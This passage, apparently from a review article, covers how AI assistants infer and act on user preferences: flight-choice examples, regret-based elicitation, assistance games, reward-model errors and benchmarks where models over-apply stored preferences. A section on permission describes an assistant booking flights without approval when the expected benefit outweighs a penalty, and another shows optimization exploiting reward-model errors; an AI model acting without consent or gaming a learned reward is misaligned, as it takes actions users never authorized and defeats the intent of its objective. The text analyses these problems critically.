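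The rule also doesn't exclude other explanations. In this benchmark, a user who turns on the eco mode of an air conditioner, a heater and a water heater has a preference called "eco". Someone who only wants a lower electricity bill would make exactly the same choices here, but might want a different flight.

The other tests rest on similar decisions:

| Test | What its designers stipulate | What a theory would have to prove |
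|---|---|---|
| Flight choices | Users apply fixed weights to known features and never err | Real choices follow this rule closely enough for the inference to hold |
| Feedback in different situations | One factor defines each situation, and an annotator can see the preference in the messages | No other preference explains the same feedback |
| Everyday conversations | Exactly one of the four replies suits the user | Every preference compatible with the history favors that reply |
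| Software settings | Supporting choices span two functions and outnumber competing ones | Such a majority determines the right setting in a new function |

### From invented users to real ones

If a model fails to extract a preference that a record clearly contains, the model is at fault. Success is harder to interpret because it depends on how the test's designers constructed the users. Yoon and colleagues assembled some users from unrelated conversations because one of their three source collections didn't record who was speaking. They chose the conversations so that each user's settings would express a common preference. Nineteen people checked the groupings and mostly agreed about which settings show a preference for low cost. Their agreement confirms what the settings mean, but not that a real person who rents compact cars also flies economy. A model could score perfectly on this test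 and still wrongly infer that someone who saves on cars in order to spend on flights wants cheap flights.

Qiu and colleagues also tested their models on 500 real people, who rated their preferences for each feature of a flight and then chose one of three flights in each of five rounds. Every system, including the ideal assistant, was much less accurate than with simulated users, because people's choices didn't always match their ratings. The ideal assistant also lost its lead to the models trained to imitate it, which handled this inconsistency better. The ideal assistant permanently eliminates any set of weights that a single choice contradicts, so one careless choice can rule out the true weights.

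The untrained models did surprisingly well with these participants after a single choice but did not improve with more choices. Qiu and colleagues attribute the good start to the models' assumptions about people in general, which are often right because most people want similar things, such as cheaper flights.

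## When knowing enough about a preference settles what to do

Assuming that a new user wants cheap flights often works because the right response to many requests doesn't depend on how that user differs from other people. With a longer record, an assistant can work out which requests these are. The bookings of A and G showed that the strictly maximizing user's weight w lies between 1/2 and 4/7. Suppose the next request offers two $300 flights, one taking 5 hours and the other 7. The user would prefer the shorter flight at every weight in that range, so the assistant can book it without learning anything more.

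The assistant can't do this with flight J, at $200 and 7.5 hours, and flight K, at $500 and 4 hours. The two costs are

J: 2w + 7.5(1 − w) = 7.5 − 5.5w

K: 5w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + w

J has the lower cost only if w exceeds 7/13 (about 0.54), and the range contains weights above and below that. If the assistant considers every weight in the range equally likely, J is the better flight with probability 6/13, or about 46 percent.

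In general, an assistant can be certain that an option is best if and only if it is best for every preference in the identified set. If some preference in the set ranks another option higher, that preference could be the user's. Here, it is enough to compare the flights at w = 1/2 and w = 4/7. Cost is linear in w, so a flight with the lower cost at both values has the lower cost everywhere in between.

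### Which facts a decision needs

With dozens of unknown weights, a designer can't check every possible preference. Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty*, prove a more practical condition for choosing the plan with the lowest total cost. The decision-maker knows only that the list of unit costs lies in some set C, which must be convex and, roughly speaking, must not include its own edges. Each observation reveals one weighted sum of those costs exactly. The observations settle the decision if and only if, for any two plans that would each be optimal for some list in C, the difference between them is a combination of the weighted sums measured and the directions in which C leaves no uncertainty.

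For example, a city looking for the cheapest subway route between two northern districts may need to survey construction costs on some streets, but not on streets far to the south that no optimal route would use. The same holds for an assistant choosing among flights with 20 features. If only two flights on the list could be this user's best, the assistant needs a single number, the difference between their values to the user, and any feature the two flights share doesn't affect that difference. If only one flight could be best, the assistant needs no further data.

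The theorem assumes exact answers to questions fixed in advance, but a user's choice shows only which of two costs is lower. Bennouna and colleagues extend the result to noisy observations. They also show that finding the smallest sufficient set of observations can be computationally very hard.

A system can find an optimal plan while much about the user's rewards remains unknown. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, simulated users with 50 unknown rewards, one for each of five actions in ten states. The system could ask whether a reward was at least a given amount. Under one strategy, it asked about the rewards that mattered most to its current plan or to the strongest alternative. It found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average, when the ranges of possible rewards still had 68 percent of their original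 total length. When it instead always halved the widest range, it reduced the total length to 16 percent but took longer to find a good plan. The simulated users answered without error, which real users would not.

### Acting while the answer is open

The assistant still has to book either J or K. One rule is to pick the flight with the highest expected utility, which here means the lowest expected cost. Because cost is linear in w, a flight's expected cost is its cost at the average weight. For a uniform belief over the range, that weight is 15/28, or about 0.536:

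| | w = 1/2 | w = 15/28 | w = 4/7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of J | 4.75 | 4.55 | 4.36 |
| Cost of K | 4.50 | 4.54 | 4.57 |

K wins narrowly. A second rule, minimax regret, picks the flight whose largest possible regret is smallest. J's largest regret is 0.25, at w = 1/2, and K's is 0.21, at w = 4/7, so this rule also selects K.

The rules disagree if other travelers' records suggest that high weights are more common. With an average weight of 0.55, J has the lower expected cost, but minimax regret still selects K because it does not use probabilities. Its guarantee therefore holds even if the prior is wrong, but a very unlikely preference can determine the booking.

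Much of the earlier work on uncertain rewards used a third rule, maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case. Suppose the assistant has seen only the choice of A, so w could be anything from 1/2 to 1, and the options are L, at $600 and 1 hour, and M, at $500 and 5 hours. M always has a cost of 5, while L's cost rises from 3.5 to 6 as w increases. Maximin selects M because its worst-case cost is lower. But M's regret can reach 1.5, while L's never exceeds 1. Maximin prioritizes users who would find every flight costly, even if the choice makes little difference to them. In Regan and Boutilier's simulations, minimax regret led to much lower actual regret than maximin.

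A low average regret in training can also hide rare failures. Suppose the cheapest flight is best in 99 percent of training requests, and booking it in the other 1 percent causes a regret of 2. A system that always books the cheapest flight has an average regret of 0.02, so it would pass a developer's limit of 0.05, but it would do badly wherever the exceptions are common. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest expected value can leave this kind of error in place, and that bringing worst-case expected regret close enough to its minimum rules the error out.

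### What an answer is worth

The assistant could also ask the user about w before booking K. Booking without asking has an expected regret of about 0.05, which is worth roughly $9 to this user. No question about w can be worth more than that, because even a perfect answer only removes the regret. At about $86 an hour, $9 is equivalent to six minutes of the user's time, so a quick question is worthwhile but a long questionnaire isn't. When the assistant is booking a 5-hour flight over a 7-hour one at the same price, a question about w is worth nothing.

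In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) apply this reasoning to prenatal testing, where the tests carry different risks of miscarriage and the best choice depends heavily on the patient's values. Clinicians often used one set of values for everyone, which led them to recommend testing to all women over 35. Their proposed system starts with a probability distribution over the patient's values, based on those of earlier patients. It asks the most valuable question, updates the distribution after each answer, and stops once the expected regret of its recommendation is small enough.

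The most valuable question is often not the one that teaches the system most about the preference. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, if the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the best threshold to ask about is one at which two strategies are equally good. Suppose an assistant knows that a traveler values an hour at between $75 and $100, and the traveler has to decide whether to pay $78 to save one. The assistant should ask whether an hour is worth more than $78. To halve the range, it would ask whether an hour is worth more than $87, and a traveler who said no would have to answer another question.

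Judging each question separately can also make a system stop too early. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, points out that if no single answer would change the decision, such a system never asks anything, even when two answers together would. Boutilier's system instead plans sequences of questions, treating the user's utility function as a hidden state that it knows only probabilistically.

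### When a generative system should ask

A request for an image or an email leaves many details open at once. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model a system that has to fill in n details, each with two possible values, 0 and 1. Users belong to one of two groups. Members of the first want 0 for every detail and members of the second want 1, except that each person departs from their group on each detail with probability p. The system knows p and the sizes of the groups. It asks about k details, gets true answers, and guesses the rest. If it guesses B of them wrongly, the user's utility is

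U = n − k − B.

An answer gets one detail right but subtracts 1 from the user's utility, so a question is worth asking only if the answer improves the other guesses. With ten details, two equally large groups and p = 0.1, a system that asks nothing gets half the details right on average, for an expected utility of 5. After one answer, it guesses the same value for the other nine details, each with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 of being right, so the expected utility is 9 × 0.82 = 7.4. A second question lowers this to 6.6, because it subtracts another 1 and doesn't make the remaining guesses any more accurate on average. If p is above 1/3, the system should ask nothing, because one answer is too poor a guide to the other details.

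The result changes when one group is much larger. With ten details, p = 0.05 and 90 percent of users in the larger group, the expected utilities are:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 9.5 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| One question | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

A system that maximizes average utility asks users no questions, so it gets nearly every detail wrong for one user in ten. A single question would almost completely fix this, but it would burden the other nine users more in total than it would help the tenth. Park and colleagues conclude that maximizing average utility systematically underserves people with unusual preferences.

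A designer can correct for this by giving more weight to users who end up with low utility. As this weight increases, the best number of questions can rise and then fall back to zero. It falls because some users will disagree with every guess and get a utility of 0 however many questions the system asks. If the designer cares only about these users, the system should make as many guesses as possible, since ten guesses are less likely to all be wrong than five.

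This reversal depends on each question lowering utility by a large amount. Park and colleagues also used 5,000 people's real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and deducted 0.3 from utility for each question instead of 1. The system had to work out which two kinds each person liked most. Asking about four kinds gave the highest average utility. With more weight on badly served users, the best number rose to nine and then to ten, and asking about all ten gave everyone a utility of 7. The average didn't improve until the third question, so a system that judged each question separately would have made the mistake that Boutilier describes.

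The model assumes the system knows exactly how common each preference is and that every user finds questions equally burdensome. A system that didn't know how common each preference is could underestimate how many people have unusual preferences and ask even less often.

### Learning and acting as one problem

In Park and colleagues' model, the system finishes asking before it acts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) combines learning and acting in what is now often called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and see each other's actions. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, their actions and a parameter θ that represents the human's preference. Only the human knows θ, and the robot starts with a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot has no separate goal of learning,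 but it gathers information whenever doing so raises the expected total reward, and the human teaches it for the same reason.

In their example, the human wants paperclips, each worth θ, and staples, each worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot sees them and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49. If the human ignored the robot, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that θ is below 1/2 and make 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

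The human should therefore make one of each whenever 51, the total value of that course, exceeds both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ, which happens when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. A robot that assumed the human was acting as if alone would conclude from one of each that θ is exactly 1/2. Users who expect an assistant to learn from their choices may likewise choose to teach it, which changes the behavior model. In the researchers' simulations of a robot learning to navigate, demonstrations chosen to teach led to lower regret than those that were optimal in themselves.

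Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can act optimally while remembering only the current state and its probabilities for θ. Once it acts alone and can learn nothing further, it should maximize the reward for the average θ. The expected-cost rule for choosing between J and K works the same way.

These results require that the human knows θ, that θ never changes, and that both players know the prior. To play the best pair of strategies, the two must also coordinate in advance, which the researchers admit isn't feasible with real people. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) drops the requirement that the human be rational and presents a method that makes larger games solvable. But the method still requires the human to know θ, which excludes users who form a preference only when asked.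 Keeping θ fixed also excludes people like Carroll and colleagues' Bob, whose preferences depend on what the system shows him.

### Why a small average error can cause a large regret

A system that learns a utility function from data will get some utilities wrong. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the regret is at most 2ε, because the system might overestimate the option it picks by ε and underestimate the best one by ε. But developers usually measure the average error, which can be small even when one error is very large.

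Suppose an assistant learns from 1,000 equally common itineraries for a user with w = 0.55. It correctly estimates that 999 of them each have a cost of 4. The last has a price of $100 and takes 60 hours, but its duration is missing from the listing and the assistant treats it as zero. The assistant estimates a cost of 0.55 when the true cost is 27.55. The average error over all itineraries is only 0.027, but an assistant that books the itinerary with the lowest estimated cost will book this one every time, with a regret of 23.55.

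The worst possible regret is

average error / probability of the rarest option in the data,

which here is 0.027/0.001 = 27. To see why, note that an option's error counts toward the average only in proportion to how often the option appears. A small enough average error does guarantee a small regret, but "small enough" depends on the rarest option. A language model can write so many different responses that most have almost no chance of appearing in the data. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest estimated reward. Its upper bound on the regret grows with the largest error in the estimates.

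Developers often limit the damage by penalizing a model for moving too far from its original behavior. The resulting model multiplies each option's original probability by exp(β × estimated utility) and rescales, where a larger β means stronger optimization. In the itinerary example, the model originally picks the 60-hour trip 0.1 percent of the time. This rises to 3 percent at β = 1 and 97 percent at β = 3. Expected regret rises from 0.02 to almost 23, even though the utility estimates stay the same. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the general problem that developers train the reward model on one distribution of responses, while optimization shifts the system toward another.

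In realistic cases, optimizing a learned reward may help at first but later reduce the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) represents all possible policies as points in a many-sided solid, where the true and learned rewards each increase steadily in some direction. Moving in the direction that raises the learned reward fastest may also raise the true reward for a while. But when the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and may then lead toward a lower true reward.

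A useful guarantee therefore has to cover the responses that the optimized system will produce. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives one for systems with the penalty just described. The regret is at most a constant times the variance of the reward error on the collected data, times a factor that measures how poorly those data cover the range of models from the one optimal for the learned reward to the one optimal for the true reward. If one of these models often gives responses that are rare in the data, the factor is large and the guarantee is weak.

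Clear differences between options help too. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that if close decisions are rare, a small squared error limits how often the system picks the wrong option. This condition is weaker than Kang's reward-gap assumption, which excludes close decisions altogether. The result doesn't help in the itinerary example, because the assistant's squared error, averaged over the itineraries, is 0.73.

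### What an exactly known preference leaves open

An assistant that knows w exactly may still book the wrong flight because it lacks a fact about the options. Suppose the 5-hour flight at $300 has a short connection that passengers miss half the time, and missing it adds six hours. The trip then takes 8 hours on average, so the 7-hour flight at the same price is better. Evidence about the user's preferences would not reveal this. Boutilier's model assumes that the system knows how likely each outcome is under each option, and Chajewska and colleagues' system needs the miscarriage risk of each test as well as the patient's values.

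The preference must also be relevant to the request. If the user asks for a flight for their elderly father, who finds long journeys exhausting, the user's w may be accurate but of little help in choosing a flight that suits him. The assistant has to judge whose preferences matter and whether they apply here, and experiments show that language models often misjudge this.

Finally, the assistant needs permission, which it can lack even when it knows w. If the user asks only what flights cost on Friday, the assistant shouldn't buy one, even if it knows which flight the user would choose. A business traveler may want flight K and have authorized the assistant to book it, but the employer may not have agreed to pay $500.

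The decision models above don't include permission as a separate condition. Boutilier assumes that the system's job is to decide for the user, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot may take any available action that raises the expected reward. A designer could add a penalty for booking without approval to the utility function, but an assistant could still book without approval whenever the expected benefit outweighed the penalty, for example when a fare was about to double. Treating permission as a limit on the available actions prevents this, because the assistant can only show, recommend or ask until the user agrees to the booking.

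The value of information doesn't account for an assistant's need to get the user's consent. If the assistant already knows that K is the best flight, the answer to "Shall I book it?" can't improve its choice of flight, so the question has no value by that measure. The assistant still has to ask, because the user hasn't yet agreed to buy a ticket.

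## Why models that recognize a preference still misuse it

An assistant that has recognized that its user likes three-star hotels still has to judge whether the user still does and whether the preference applies to this trip. Language models make these judgments much better when asked directly than when writing an answer. The experiments suggest, but do not establish, that models can make these judgments and fail to act on them when writing.

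### Preferences that have become doubtful

The benchmark by Dey and colleagues follows 250 invented users through 10 to 14 sessions each, in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi or Indonesian. One of them, Beverley, organizes reunions for a university and normally books three-star hotels. The status of this preference is *established* as long as she has stated it and nothing contradicts it. It becomes *uncertain* when she writes that for one reunion "we might push the boat out a bit". If newer evidence supersedes the preference, its status is *revised* until she states what she wants instead.

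An assistant can act on a preference, ask an open question, check whether the preference still holds, offer several options, or acknowledge that the preference seems to have changed. The researchers showed people 500 conversations and asked which reply they preferred. When the preference was established, 90 percent of choices went to replies that simply acted on it. When it was uncertain or revised, fewer than 10 percent did. The researchers used these choices to define which strategies are suitable for each status, and acting on the old preference is suitable only if it is established.

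They then tested eight models in two ways. In the selection test, a model picks one of four replies, two of which are suitable. In the writing test, it writes its own reply, and a panel of language models identifies the reply's main strategy. Averaged over the eight models, the results were:

| Status of the preference | Selected a suitable reply | Wrote a suitable reply | Wrote a reply that mainly acted on the preference |
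|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.3% | 83.1% | 83% |
| Uncertain | 82.4% | 36.9% | 59% |
| Revised | 83.5% | 47.9% | 52% |

GPT-5.4 wrote suitable replies most often, but only 62 percent of the time for uncertain preferences and 68 percent for revised ones. Acting on the preference was the most common strategy for every model and every status, except for Claude Opus 4.7 on revised preferences.

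### Valid preferences that don't fit the situation

A preference can be up to date and still be the wrong guide to a request. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests this with 1,227 pairs of situations. The stored preference and the request are the same in both situations, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. For example, a user who likes mouth-numbingly hot food asks what to order at a noodle place. In one situation the user is eating alone, and in the other the user is sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The preference appears in a list of 16 stored memories, so the model doesn't have to infer what the user likes.

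The selection test gives the model the same four replies in both situations. One follows the preference, two set it aside, and one is off topic. The model succeeds on a pair only if it picks the reply that follows the preference where the preference fits, and one of the two that set it aside where it doesn't. In the writing test, both answers must handle the preference correctly and suit their situations.

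| Model | Pairs correct when selecting | Pairs correct when writing | Written pairs that used the preference in both situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
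| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

In one of Lu and colleagues' pairs, the stored preference rules out all coffee except hand-poured, single-origin coffee. The user is at a counter in a market hall and asks what to order. Claude Opus 5 correctly selects the hand-poured coffee when the user's prepaid wristband has plenty of credit, and the house drip coffee when the credit covers only the self-serve urn. When it writes its own answers, it again recommends hand-poured coffee in the first situation, but in the second it begins "Skip the urn" and suggests spending the credit on food and walking to another shop for coffee. A user who drinks nothing else might welcome this advice, but the user asked what to order at this counter, and the credit may not cover the food either.

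### What a selection score measures

Guessing produces some of the correct selections. In Dey and colleagues' test, a model that guesses is right half the time. Suppose a model knows the answer in a share k of cases and guesses in the rest. Its score is then

k + (1 − k)/2.

A score of 82.4 percent corresponds to k = 65 percent, 83.5 percent to 67 percent, and 90.3 percent to 81 percent. With this correction, the gap between selecting and writing disappears for established preferences but remains large for the other two kinds.

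Three of the five strategies suit an uncertain preference and four suit a revised one, so a model that chose its strategy at random would get writing scores of 60 percent for uncertain preferences and 80 percent for revised ones. On average, the tested models scored far lower, and only GPT-5.4 beat chance, with 62 percent for uncertain preferences. Not knowing a preference's status can't fully explain these low scores, because most of the models would have done better by choosing at random without knowing the status. They have a strong bias toward acting on whatever preference they have.

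A more serious objection is that the selection test shows the model the right answer, so a model might recognize a good reply that it would never have written itself. Dey and colleagues also made the unsuitable replies easy to spot. They required each flaw to appear in the reply's first sentence, and kept a set of replies only if a judge model ranked both suitable ones above both unsuitable ones.

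The options can even reveal the answer to a model that knows nothing about the user. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, gave a model multiple-choice questions about users' preferences but withheld the conversations. It answered 56 percent correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. One question concerned a user who found gym routines monotonous. The right answer, dancing at community events, stood out because the other three options were routine workouts.

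Lu and colleagues found a similar effect in their own selection test. When they withheld the memories from five models, the models still picked the preference-following reply in 30 to 40 percent of the situations where it fit and in only 2 to 3 percent of those where it didn't. For each model, the difference between these two rates was more than half the difference with the memories. Much of the models' success therefore came from matching replies to situations, which doesn't require judgment about the preference.

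To meet this objection, a researcher has to ask for the judgment without showing any replies. Lu and colleagues did this with a classifier that saw the preference, the request and the situation. It classified the preference as applicable in 88 percent of the situations where it applied and in 25 percent of those where it didn't. That is about as good as the best model's selections, so the descriptions contain enough information for the judgment. But this result comes from one classifier and doesn't show how each of the eight models would have judged.

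Lu and colleagues also warn that their selecting and writing scores are not directly comparable, because the two tests use different scoring rules. The writing test excludes pairs in which an answer covers both possibilities, such as by suggesting one dish for a user who is alone and another for a user with company. It also excludes pairs with invalid outputs, and the two exclusions together remove 6 to 18 percent of each model's pairs. Even if every excluded pair counted as a success, the best writing score would rise only to about 29 percent.

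One of their checks counts how often a model used the preference in both of its written answers, considering only pairs where it selected correctly in both situations. This avoids comparing the two scores. Claude Opus 5 used the preference in both answers in 641 of 719 pairs, and across all eight models the rate ranged from 72 to 92 percent. We can therefore infer little about what a model will write from its correct selections.

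Dey and colleagues' result also depends on how they scored the written replies. Many replies acted on the preference and added a question, and the researchers counted only the main strategy. If they gave credit for any suitable strategy in the reply, the writing scores would rise to about 48 percent for uncertain preferences and 55 percent for revised ones, but most of the gap would remain.

### Model graders and invented users

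Language models graded the written answers in both studies. Fifteen people checked Dey and colleagues' benchmark, and their judgments of which replies were acceptable largely matched the model panel's, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, they checked the benchmark's own replies, each written to display one strategy. Replies that mix several strategies will be harder to classify.

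In Lu and colleagues' study, a single model graded all the written answers, and nobody checked its grading. When the researchers withheld the memories, the grader's average score for preference use fell from between 65 and 88 to between 7 and 16, on a scale from 0 to 100, so it wasn't finding the preference in every answer. But this result doesn't show how well the grader did its other task, which was to decide whether an answer suited its situation.

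Two human annotators judged 200 pairs of situations, after the researchers had revised the wording in 107 of them. Both annotators agreed with the researchers about which situation called for the preference in 180 pairs, and both chose the other situation in 16. If the tested pairs contain errors at a similar rate, the errors are too few to explain why models usually used the preference in both situations.

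The labels in Dey and colleagues' benchmark raise a different problem because they depend partly on a hidden plan for how each user's tastes will change. In the published excerpt, Beverley's preference is labeled revised, although the only sign shown is her remark about pushing the boat out. A model that labeled it uncertain instead would do little worse, since every strategy that suits an uncertain preference also suits a revised one.

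Neither study involved people with preferences of their own. Dey and colleagues' annotators chose replies on behalf of invented users, and a real person in Beverley's position might prefer a quick list of three-star hotels to a question. The simulated users didn't always care about the strategy either. When preferences were uncertain, they accepted 66 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's replies, although only 45 percent were suitable. The experiments are therefore better evidence that models fail to adapt than that this failure bothers users.

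### A different judgment when an answer is due

When Dey and colleagues also told the models which strategy to use, the models carried it out on 95 percent of turns, whatever the status of the preference. So the models can write a reply that checks or hedges, and their errors come from choosing the wrong strategy. This doesn't show that they know which strategy to choose, because the researchers had chosen it for them.

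Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, tested how models choose which preferences to apply, without showing any replies. They gave four open-weight models a request and several stored preferences. In one condition the model only labeled each preference as one to apply or suppress, and in another it only wrote an answer. On one set of tasks, Gemma 4 31B correctly labeled 99 percent of the preferences it should suppress. But when it answered the same requests, those preferences heavily influenced its answers, and their influence scored 9.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

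In a further condition, the model labeled the preferences and then wrote an answer in the same response. Many of the labels differed from those it gave when labeling was the only task. Ministral 3 8B's accuracy in labeling preferences it should suppress fell from 84 percent to 19 percent. If models had recognized that a preference didn't apply and merely failed to act on this, the labels would have stayed correct. In eleven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, wrong labels that the answer followed outnumbered correct labels that it ignored.

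These labels also avoid some of the problems with grading, since the researchers could compare them directly with the benchmark's answers.

A model could reach worse decisions for two reasons. It might become less able to tell preferences that apply from those that don't, or it might become more likely to apply all of them. To find out which, Jang and colleagues measured how much more probable the model made "apply" than "suppress" for each preference, before it had written any of its answer. Announcing that an answer would follow raised this score for both kinds of preference. Announcing that the model would have to write a fixed phrase, "Task completed.", had little effect or lowered the score.

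The scores still separated the two kinds of preference about as well as before, so the models had kept nearly all their ability to distinguish them but had become biased toward applying both. Jang and colleagues then used separate examples to estimate the average rise in scores and subtracted it from each score. On the tasks where Ministral 3 8B had done badly, this raised its share of correct "suppress" labels from 15 to 71 percent.

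Asking a model for the labels in a separate request, then putting them into the prompt for its answer, also helped. For Gemma 4 31B, the influence of unsuitable preferences fell from 9.4 to 1.1 on a scale that starts at 1, while its use of suitable preferences stayed at 8.2. The gain was smaller when the model had to infer the preferences from earlier conversation, with the influence of unsuitable preferences falling only from 6.8 to 4.9.

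These results come from models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. The same bias could explain why the much larger models in Lu and colleagues' study tend to use a preference in both situations, but whether it does remains an open question.

### What a probe result establishes

The claim that a model "knows but doesn't act" often rests on probes like those Dey and colleagues fitted to four open-weight models in the flight experiments. The probes correctly classified a preference as established, uncertain or revised 80.5 percent of the time, and predicted the strategy of the model's next reply 70 percent of the time. Guessing would give 33 and 20 percent, respectively.

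The first result shows that a simple calculation can extract information about the preference's status from the activations, but not that the model has drawn any conclusion about that status. Words such as "might" and "not decided" in a message leave traces in the activations, and a probe can learn to associate those traces with uncertainty.

A probe's success in reading the status also doesn't establish that the status affects the reply. When Dey and colleagues removed the part of the activations from which the probe read the status, the share of suitable replies changed by 0.3 percentage points. Amplifying that part changed the share by 1.2 points. Neither change was statistically significant. The status and the strategy the model was about to use also occupied almost unrelated directions in the activations. By contrast, when Tsvilodub and colleagues made similar changes to the better-trained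 flight model, they usually had the right effect on its recommendation.

Despite the lack of an effect, the models might still use the status through another copy of the information that the researchers left untouched, as Dey and colleagues acknowledge. Their results do show that an accurate probe shouldn't be treated as evidence that a model uses the information.

Jang and colleagues' probes have a similar limit. A probe fitted while the model was only labeling preferences also worked while the model was writing answers, so the information about which preferences applied was still present, but this doesn't show that the model used it. Their change to the labeling score does provide evidence about use, because changing the labels changed the answers that followed. That evidence applies only to a model that states its decision first, a step that an ordinary request doesn't include.

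In Lu and colleagues' study, the preference is easy to recognize because the input states it. The model also has to judge whether the preference applies, and a correct representation of what someone likes doesn't include that judgment.

### What prompts and reminders change

If models lacked only one piece of information, a prompt could supply it. Dey and colleagues tried several prompts:

| Addition to the prompt | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
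|---|---|---|---|
| Correct status of each preference | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Rules for when to use each strategy | −0.8 | +3.0 | +3.5 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | −1.5 | +2.7 | +3.4 |
| Three worked examples | −3.4 | +3.5 | +4.7 |

The numbers are percentage-point changes in the share of suitable replies. Telling a model the correct status had almost no effect, so not knowing the status can't be the main problem. The other prompts made models generally more cautious, which helped when a preference was doubtful and hurt when it was established. None of the prompts gave a model both the status and the rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could combine them.

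The researchers also let each model write five replies and kept the best. This added less than one point, which suggests that a model seldom changes its strategy between attempts.

Lu and colleagues tried a prompt explaining that a preference can be true without applying to the situation. In the selection test, Claude Opus 5 then chose the preference-following reply in 3.6 percent of the situations where it didn't fit, down from 11.5 percent. But it also chose that reply in fewer of the situations where it did fit, 67.6 percent instead of 76.4. Seven of the eight models showed this trade-off. *BenchPreS* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which models use all preferences more or use them all less, instead of choosing among them. On that benchmark, models applied up to 86 percent of the preferences they should have suppressed.

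The prompt helped less with written answers. It raised GPT-6 Astra's share of correct pairs from 17.9 to 26.8 percent. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro used the preference in both situations slightly more often than before.

A model can also fail by ignoring a preference it should apply. Guo and colleagues tested this with 100 invented users whose preferences appeared in long histories full of unrelated conversation. Before the final question, they added a one-sentence reminder to recall the user's preferences and answer accordingly. In histories of about 142,000 tokens, the reminder helped GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini about as much as three worked examples or a search for the five most relevant exchanges. These models could evidently find the preference but often didn't use it until reminded.

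The reminder also helped models extend a preference to a new subject, such as from cruelty-free cosmetics to eco-friendly cleaning products. Five other models did better on these new-subject questions with the reminder than they did on questions about the original preferences without it. In the longest histories, about 247,000 tokens, the search helped the two GPT-5 models more than the reminder did, so part of their difficulty there was finding the preference.

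But every question in this test called for the preference. A model that followed the reminder blindly would not be penalized here, but it would answer wrongly in half of Lu and colleagues' situations. A developer who tested only for neglected preferences could add the reminder, see the scores rise, and not notice that the assistant had become worse at setting preferences aside.

### What training changes

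Training helped more than prompting. Dey and colleagues trained four open-weight models on about 24,000 turns involving a separate set of invented users. Reinforcement learning that rewarded good replies raised the average share of suitable replies from 48.0 to 55.5 percent.

The researchers then added a reward for the choice of strategy. Early in each reply, a probe estimated which strategies the model was likely to use. The model earned more reward the closer this estimate came to the mix of strategies that people preferred for the preference's true status. This raised the share of suitable replies to 65.5 percent. It also carried over better to new users, with the score dropping 6.5 points instead of 11.5 between users like those in training and those in the benchmark. Simulated users accepted 48.0 percent of the replies, compared with 43.5 percent under the simpler reward.

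Dey and colleagues designed the added reward to connect the model's representation of the status to its choice of strategy. The higher scores are consistent with this connection but don't prove it. The added reward also gives the model more detailed feedback, since it reflects how often people prefer each strategy, while the simpler reward treats all suitable strategies alike. The model might have learned more from this feedback without making new use of its representation of the status. One test would be to remove that representation again after training, which should make suitable replies less common if the model has come to depend on it.
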